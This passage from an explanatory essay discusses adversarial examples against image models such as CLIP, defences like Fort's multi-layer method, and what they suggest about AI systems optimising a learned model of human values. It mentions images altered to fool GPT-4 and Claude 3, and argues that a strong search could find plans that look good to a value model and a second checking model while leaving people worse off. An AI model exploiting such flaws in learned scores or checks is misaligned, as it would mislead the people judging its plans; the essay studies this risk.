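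Larger models may also come closer to human vision without adversarial training. People classify an object by its shape about 96 per cent of the time when its surface texture suggests a different category. According to a comment on Davis's essay, a vision model with 22 billion parameters did so 87 per cent of the time, more than any earlier model. The commenter suspects that part of the improvement came from deliberate changes to the models' design and training. Even a model that matched people on shape could still make other errors.

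Fort is more pessimistic about adversarial training, which he describes as patching mistakes one at a time when there are far too many to patch. He quotes Nicholas Carlini, who studies adversarial attacks, as saying that his field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere". Fort instead classifies several blurred and noisy copies of a picture together and combines the predictions from different layers of the network. If a picture of a dog is altered so that the classifier labels it a car, its features in the intermediate layers are still mostly dog-like. He reports robustness that matches or exceeds the best earlier results with 100 to 1,000 times less computation, but considers the problem unsolved.

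Even complete success with images might not carry over to values. Adversarial training assumes that a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a cat, so the original label can be reused. A comment on Davis's essay argues that nobody could make this assumption about the future of the world. Another comment gives the example of a business plan, where a tiny change can decide whether the company succeeds. People would have to judge each altered case, which would be slow, and they might be fooled by adversarial examples too. Fort doubts that a small change to a picture could ever make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, but Gaziv and colleagues' results show that people are not completely immune to such changes.

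### Pictures are easier to judge than plans

CLIP is a small model from 2021, and its worst failures may be weak evidence about later systems. GPT-4o is much harder to mislead with handwritten notes. That is progress on a known weakness, but it isn't evidence about the maximum of any score. However, Fort and a colleague altered images in ways that fooled GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are much larger than CLIP but are now old too.

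CLIP also has no goals. In every case above, a person wrote the program that raised the score. The images can therefore show what may happen when a system pursues a learned score, but not whether an AI system would adopt that score as its goal. Davis says that having the right concept is necessary for doing the right thing, but perhaps not sufficient. An AI system could understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else, and the images provide no evidence about that risk.

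The comparison may make the problem with values look easier than it is. Anyone can see that a noise pattern isn't a painting, and researchers noticed the misspelled number above the turtles by looking at the picture. It is much harder, even for experts, to tell whether a complicated plan would leave people better off. A model of human values would be trained on their judgements, so it could learn which plans look good to them. A strong search might then find plans that look excellent but wouldn't leave people better off. A second model trained on the same judgements would probably make the same mistake.

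People improved CLIP-guided pictures largely by keeping the search close to natural images, which was possible because they had millions of photographs to learn from. There is no comparable collection of good futures for a system meant to pursue human values. Such a system might avoid the strangest mistakes by staying close to past human decisions, but it would also rule out good plans that nobody has tried.
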